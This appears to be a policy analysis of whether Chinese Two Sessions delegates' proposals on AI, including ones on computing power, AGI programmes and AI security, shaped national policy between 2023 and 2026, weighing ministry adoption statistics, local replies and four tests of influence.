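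Zhou said the danger to guard against had shifted from models saying the wrong thing to agents doing the wrong thing. He said agents should have limits on their permissions, data and tools, a person should confirm their important actions, and operators should be able to stop them at any point. These are sensible precautions that any competent company could apply. He also recommended security models and teams of security agents, which his company, 360, sells.

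### Who is missing from the sample

The 2026 session had 2,878 NPC deputies and 2,125 CPPCC members, according to CCAS's *China's 2026 "Two Sessions"* (2026). The six people in the table make up about one in 830 of them. They are also not typical, because the press prefers to cover famous executives. A provincial engineer who filed a careful proposal on testing AI for dangerous abilities might have received no coverage.

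The selection rules favour company heads and senior academics, so a young researcher who studies loss of control is unlikely to have a seat. The press also cannot report views that delegates keep private, and a delegate who supported a secret AGI programme would have little reason to tell a journalist about it.

Delegates' silence about catastrophe is especially hard to interpret at the Two Sessions because they may avoid contradicting the leadership. The Center for China Analysis at the Asia Society concluded that the 2026 meetings showed "how completely the system revolves around Xi Jinping". A prediction of human extinction would clash with a government report that presents AI as a source of jobs and growth.

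Zhou's statements show how much the setting can affect what someone says about AI risk. He publicly expressed alarm about ChatGPT in early 2023, but press reports of his AI proposal that March did not include it. In September 2026 he told People's Daily that good safeguards could keep AI under human control, and a month later he called loss of control certain. These two statements don't quite contradict each other, since he thought people could contain the damage, but the People's Daily interview left out most of his alarm.

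Other delegates may hold back in the same way, but the forum does not explain every delegate's silence on AI safety. The subject was not forbidden, since Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for human control of AI at the 2024 session. Zhu also had many chances to warn of disaster in speeches and interviews elsewhere, and in one of them he mocked people who give such warnings.

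## Whether the proposals changed policy

Chinese ministries answer almost every suggestion and CPPCC proposal that reaches them. State Council departments handled 8,783 suggestions and 4,813 CPPCC proposals in 2024, and 8,754 suggestions and 4,868 proposals in 2025. Each winter the government announces how many ideas they adopted, reporting about five thousand a year. That total may overstate delegates' influence because offices use "adopted" loosely. The published accounts of these announcements include no examples concerning AI.

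### What the ministries count

The figures for 2023 come from People's Daily, those for 2024 from Xinhua's *China's State Council completes handling of proposals, suggestions from national lawmakers* (2025), and those for 2025 from CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026).

| Year | Suggestions handled | CPPCC proposals handled | Ideas adopted | Policy measures that followed |
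|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,955 | 4,525 | About 4,700 | Over 2,000 |
| 2024 | 8,783 | 4,813 | Over 5,000 | Over 2,000 |
| 2025 | 8,754 | 4,868 | Over 4,900 | Over 2,200 |

The figures for ideas adopted and documents handled use different units, so they can't be combined into a success rate. Dividing the first by the second gives 36 to 38 percent every year, but according to Gao, a health newspaper reporter who covered the February 2025 briefing in Chinese, officials count submissions by document and adopted advice by item. Liu Qingfeng's AGI plan was one document with nine measures. A ministry that liked only his ideas on schools could count one item as adopted and ignore the other eight. If several adopted items came from the same document, fewer than a third of submissions may have had any effect. The ministries also count the submissions and adopted items themselves.

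The examples officials chose for the briefing vary in quality. A vice-minister of finance cited a 3 percent rise in pensions, but the government has raised pensions every year since 2005 and would very probably have done so again without advice. A vice-minister of civil affairs gave a better example, in which his ministry had handled 87 related submissions and put some of their content into a named central document on elderly care.

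### What "adopted" means in a reply

A reply from Pudong, a district of Shanghai, shows what a local office may mean by adoption, though a national ministry might be stricter. In early 2025 the district's federation of industry and commerce proposed faster development of large models. The Pudong New Area Science, Technology and Economic Commission consulted at least five other offices and marked the result "solved or adopted" in its reply, *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第049号提案的答复* (23 April 2025).

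The officials then described what Pudong was already doing. In 2024, the National Data Administration had approved a project to coordinate computing centres with the power supply. The district's existing policy gave vouchers to buyers of large-model services and rewarded companies for installing clusters of a thousand chips or more. Sixteen local companies had passed the national security assessment. The officials promised to keep expanding computing power and collections of training text, but did not identify anything they had added or changed because of the proposal.

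The reply's section on *anquan* and privacy concerns security in the ordinary sense. The district monitors more than 40,000 government network assets for weaknesses, and since October 2024 a service station has advised AI companies on matters such as content and data protection. The officials did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities.

Other offices use "adopted" just as loosely. Jiading District Education Bureau's *对区政协七届五次会议第25-143号提案的答复* (2025), from another Shanghai district, marks a proposal on AI education "fully adopted" but describes its opening suggestion as highly consistent with the bureau's existing arrangements. Fujian Department of Finance's *关于省十四届人大四次会议第20261657号建议的答复* (2026) responds to a provincial deputy's request for support for an AI industrial park in Minqing county. The reply carries grade A, which Chinese offices normally give to requests they have met.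 The department listed 121 million yuan for the digital economy and a number of investment funds open to AI companies, but made no commitment to the park.

Officials have reason to write like this, since they have to answer, a refusal may annoy the delegate, and listing existing work takes little effort. Still, an active deputy can probably expect some proposals to be carried out. Xie (2026) quotes Wu Meifang, an NPC deputy who has submitted 34 suggestions or motions in a little over eight years. She said that all of them received replies and some have been carried out, though she was speaking at an event that the NPC held to publicise its successes.

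### Four tests of influence

A friendly reply is weak evidence that a proposal changed policy. The proposal should also have come before the policy and matched it in detail, and the government should not already have been doing the same thing. Ideally, an official would also have credited the proposal with a particular change.

Timing can rule out a claim that a proposal changed policy, but it does little to support one. Ministries receive more than 13,000 submissions a year, so almost any policy will resemble something a delegate asked for earlier.

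A match on an unusual detail is much better evidence that a proposal influenced policy than a match on a common topic. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that officials drew on a particular proposal when writing an AI plan. The proposal covers computing power, and any plan that drew on it would too. But so would 80 percent of other plans, so finding computing power in the plan raises the chance of influence only from 10 to 12 percent. Now suppose the proposal recommends paying for computing centres with a special kind of bond, which would appear in half of the plans that drew on the proposal but only 2 percent of the others. Finding the bond in the plan raises the chance from 10 percent to 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 74 percent.

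A proposal can still influence a project that officials had already started, by speeding it up or altering it. The delegate then deserves credit only for that change.

| Proposal and closest policy | Came first? | Match in detail? | New to the government? | Official credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun's AGI programme, 2023; the Politburo's sentence on AGI, April 2023 | Yes, by almost eight weeks | No; only the term matches | No; Beijing had already promised help for a rival to ChatGPT | None known |
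| Kou Gang's computing network, 2023; the interconnection plan, 2025 | Yes | Largely | No; work began in 2021 | None known |
| Deputies' motion for an AI law, 2023; the State Council's legislative plan, June 2023 | Yes, by three months | In the title | Unclear | None known |
| Liu Qingfeng's AGI plan, 2024; the AI+ opinions and Five-Year Plan | Yes | In subjects, seldom in particulars | Partly; the premier announced AI+ at the same session | None known |
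| Zhou Hongyi's security standards, 2024; TC260's framework, September 2024 | Yes, by six months | Partly, in the types of risk | No; TC260 already had a first standard | None known |
| Qi Xiangdong's security subsidies, 2024; no comparable national scheme known | – | – | – | – |
| Lei Jun's deepfake law, 2025; the labelling rules, March 2025 | No | Only on platforms' duties | No; a draft was public in September 2024 | No; the regulator cited research and public consultation |
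| Zhang Yunquan's national computing cluster, 2025; very large clusters in the 2026 Government Work Report | Yes, by a year | Partly | Partly; companies were already building large clusters | None known |

None of the cases passes every test. Kou's comes closest on detail, but work on the network was already under way.

Zhang called for a national team in 2024 and a large national computing cluster in 2025. In 2026, the premier's report included "very large" computing clusters among the country's new infrastructure projects. Huanqiu (2026) quotes an official at a planning-commission research centre as saying that the clusters would improve the supply of computing power. Zhang had given the same reason, but so had everyone else who had compared Chinese computing centres with American ones.

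The science ministry did not seem to see a need for the new plan Liu had requested. On 24 March 2024, less than three weeks after his request, vice-minister Wu Zhaohui described the government's AI policy at a forum in Beijing. According to a summary from the China Development Research Foundation, he presented the policy as an implementation of the 2017 plan, with the AI+ initiative as a recent addition.

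The AI law is the hardest case to judge. The deputies' motion may have helped get it onto the State Council's legislative plan, or a ministry may already have been preparing it for months. China still had no such law three years later, so the motion influenced the plan at most.

### AI in the Government Work Reports

The premier reads the Government Work Report on the day the NPC opens, and the NPC sends that year's suggestions to ministries some weeks later. Delegates can ask for small amendments during the session, but any effect of their proposals on the report should mostly appear the following year.

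The March 2023 report came a day after Zhu's proposal made the news and contained no AI+ initiative. A year later the premier, Li Qiang, announced one. In a paper for the city's legislature, the Hong Kong government (2025) quotes the passage, which also called for more research on big data and AI, wider use of both, and internationally competitive digital industries. AI Safety in China noted that the 2024 report did not mention AGI, large models or fundamental AI research. Zhu had appealed for an effort on the scale of the atomic bomb. Whether or not the drafters knew of his appeal, they chose a programme for using the technology, which was closer to the opposite of what he had asked for.

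Large models first appeared in the premier's report in 2025. gov.cn's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025) reports that the government would support their "extensive application" and develop AI phones and computers, smart electric cars and intelligent robots. This was support for using large models, whereas Liu had wanted the state to pay for building better ones. The list of products closely resembles Xiaomi's range, and Lei had published a request for subsidies on AI devices the day before the premier read out the report. But the government had finished drafting the report by the time Lei published his request, so the similarity is not evidence that the request influenced it.

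The 2026 government work report shifted the emphasis to agents. According to Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026), it also called for large-scale commercial use of AI in key industries and for new businesses built around AI. Xinhua's text of the speech lists robots and brain–computer interfaces among the industries of the future, but AGI is again missing.

The 2026 report also promised, for the first time, better measures to help people find work and start businesses as AI develops. Liu had asked for research on job losses in March 2023. But in October 2025 the Party's Central Committee had called for assessments of AI's effect on employment, which is a much more recent source for a report written that winter.

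Liu's own comments suggest that ideas also pass from official policy to the people making proposals. In his March 2026 interview with the China Securities Journal, he welcomed the report's passage on smart devices and agents, a theme that already suited his company, and said the attention to AI gave him confidence in the future.

### The planning commission's line on safety

Safety made less progress in these reports. Concordia AI noted that the 2025 report did not address AI safety. Chen Changsheng, who had helped lead the drafting, did tell reporters that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety", but he was discussing international governance.

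The NDRC, the state's planning agency, went a little further in its own annual report to the NPC. The March 2025 report referred for the first time to "integrating safety and ethics into AI R&D and applications". This is fairly close to Zhou's argument a year earlier for building security into models from the start.

The Party leadership is a likelier source. In July 2024 the Central Committee passed a resolution that linked AI safety with national security. On 25 February 2025, a week before the session, the government issued a new national emergency plan that listed AI among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial trouble. Three days later Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session that treated AI as a matter of public security, along with food, medicines and natural disasters. A planning official did not need Zhou's proposal as a reason to mention safety. Someone in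 the commission may have read it, but building safety in early is standard engineering advice, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

### Other ways to reach officials

Even if a policy came from a delegate, it may not have come from their proposal, because delegates who founded large companies or head well-known laboratories can often talk to officials directly.

Much of this contact takes place outside the meetings, as it did around the 2024 session. According to AI Safety in China, the head of the NDRC visited Baidu, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (a different institute from Zhu's) and the start-ups Baichuan and Zhipu on 2 March. Premier Li visited Baidu and the academy on 13 March, two days after the NPC closed. None of the delegates named in the table above runs any of these organisations. Showing the premier a model in person has probably done more to promote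 large models than submitting a proposal that a ministry has yet to answer.

The Beijing city government created a committee of AI experts on 1 March 2024, with members from Baidu, Zhipu, Peking and Tsinghua universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At its first meeting, the committee discussed AGI, chips, and AI safety and governance. One member, Zeng Yi of the Academy of Sciences, had publicly expressed serious concern about the most advanced AI. His seat gave him a chance to argue with officials in person, which people who submit proposals usually don't get. The committee advises only the city government, but most of China's large-model companies were based in Beijing.

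Some people help with the Work Report itself. In January 2025 Premier Li invited Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, to a meeting on the draft, though Liang belongs to neither the NPC nor the CPPCC. Lei, who has a seat, spoke the next month at Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs. If Lei's views on smart devices appear in a later policy, nobody outside the government can tell whether an official read his suggestion or heard him speak.

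Companies also deal with ministries through industry bodies. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including iFlytek and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments drafted by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models by attacking them and support research on the safety of advanced AI. A think tank under the industry ministry then asked them for details by 15 March 2025. iFlytek, Liu's company, promised the alliance more on safety than Liu had requested from the state in his AGI plan. Legal scholars used another channel, publishing draft laws.

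Leaders also hear about AI at study sessions, where scholars often lecture them. The Politburo held one on AI in April 2025. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that Li chaired another for the State Council on 11 February 2026, three weeks before that year's Two Sessions. What leaders say at these sessions spreads quickly through public institutions. The Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made the report of the Politburo session compulsory reading for staff and students in its study guide for May 2025. The guide listed an article by the NPC deputy Gao Wen on Xi's remarks about AI as optional reading, and included the delegates' March discussions of AI further down as background.

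### How much credit do the delegates deserve?

Some proposals on subjects other than AI have influenced policy, according to the CPPCC Standing Committee's March 2026 report on proposals. Officials drew on proposals when they worked on a law on ethnic unity and when they brought school bullying under the law on public-order offences. The report also names a policy document that incorporated proposals on carbon accounting and the carbon market. Proposals can therefore change what officials write, and AI policy should be no exception.

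Any effect on AI policy is most likely in small matters. An official already drafting a plan for computing networks has to decide how users will log in, who pays and which centres must join. Kou had views on logins and payments that a ministry could easily accept. Such changes rarely make the news, and because most proposals are unpublished, outsiders could not recognise a clause borrowed from one. The CPPCC also rewrites good proposals as internal briefings, so an idea may reach senior officials without its author's name.

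A proposal can also help an official who already agrees with it. Someone in the industry ministry who wants more money for Chinese chips can point out that a well-known deputy has asked for the same thing. This kind of influence would not show up in the text of a policy and would fail most of the four tests.

The case that proposals did not change policy is stronger for national strategy. In the same report, the CPPCC mentions proposals on AI only together with those on biomanufacturing and nuclear technology, and says that as a group they provided "important reference" for policy on new industries. AI was among the most popular subjects of the 2025 session, so if a proposal had produced an AI policy, the CPPCC would have had good reason to publicize it, as it did with school bullying.

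The features that distinguished the delegates' proposals have also mostly failed to become policy. China has no Two Bombs programme for AGI, no national team to choose the design of its chips, no five-year special projects for base models of the kind Liu described and no separate law on deepfakes. The parts that did become policy, such as more computing power and better data, were ones many other people also wanted.

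According to its own report, the CPPCC publishes lists of suggested topics to help members choose well and holds briefings for them on important issues. When a member submits a proposal on one of these topics and a policy follows within months, the proposal may have reflected the government's existing plans rather than influenced them.

On present evidence, the proposals probably changed some details of AI policy but did not set its direction. A single document could change that judgement for any of the cases. For instance, if the NDRC had told Zhang in writing that it added the very large clusters after reading his proposal, he would deserve much more credit than the table gives him. A reply like Pudong's would not change the judgement.
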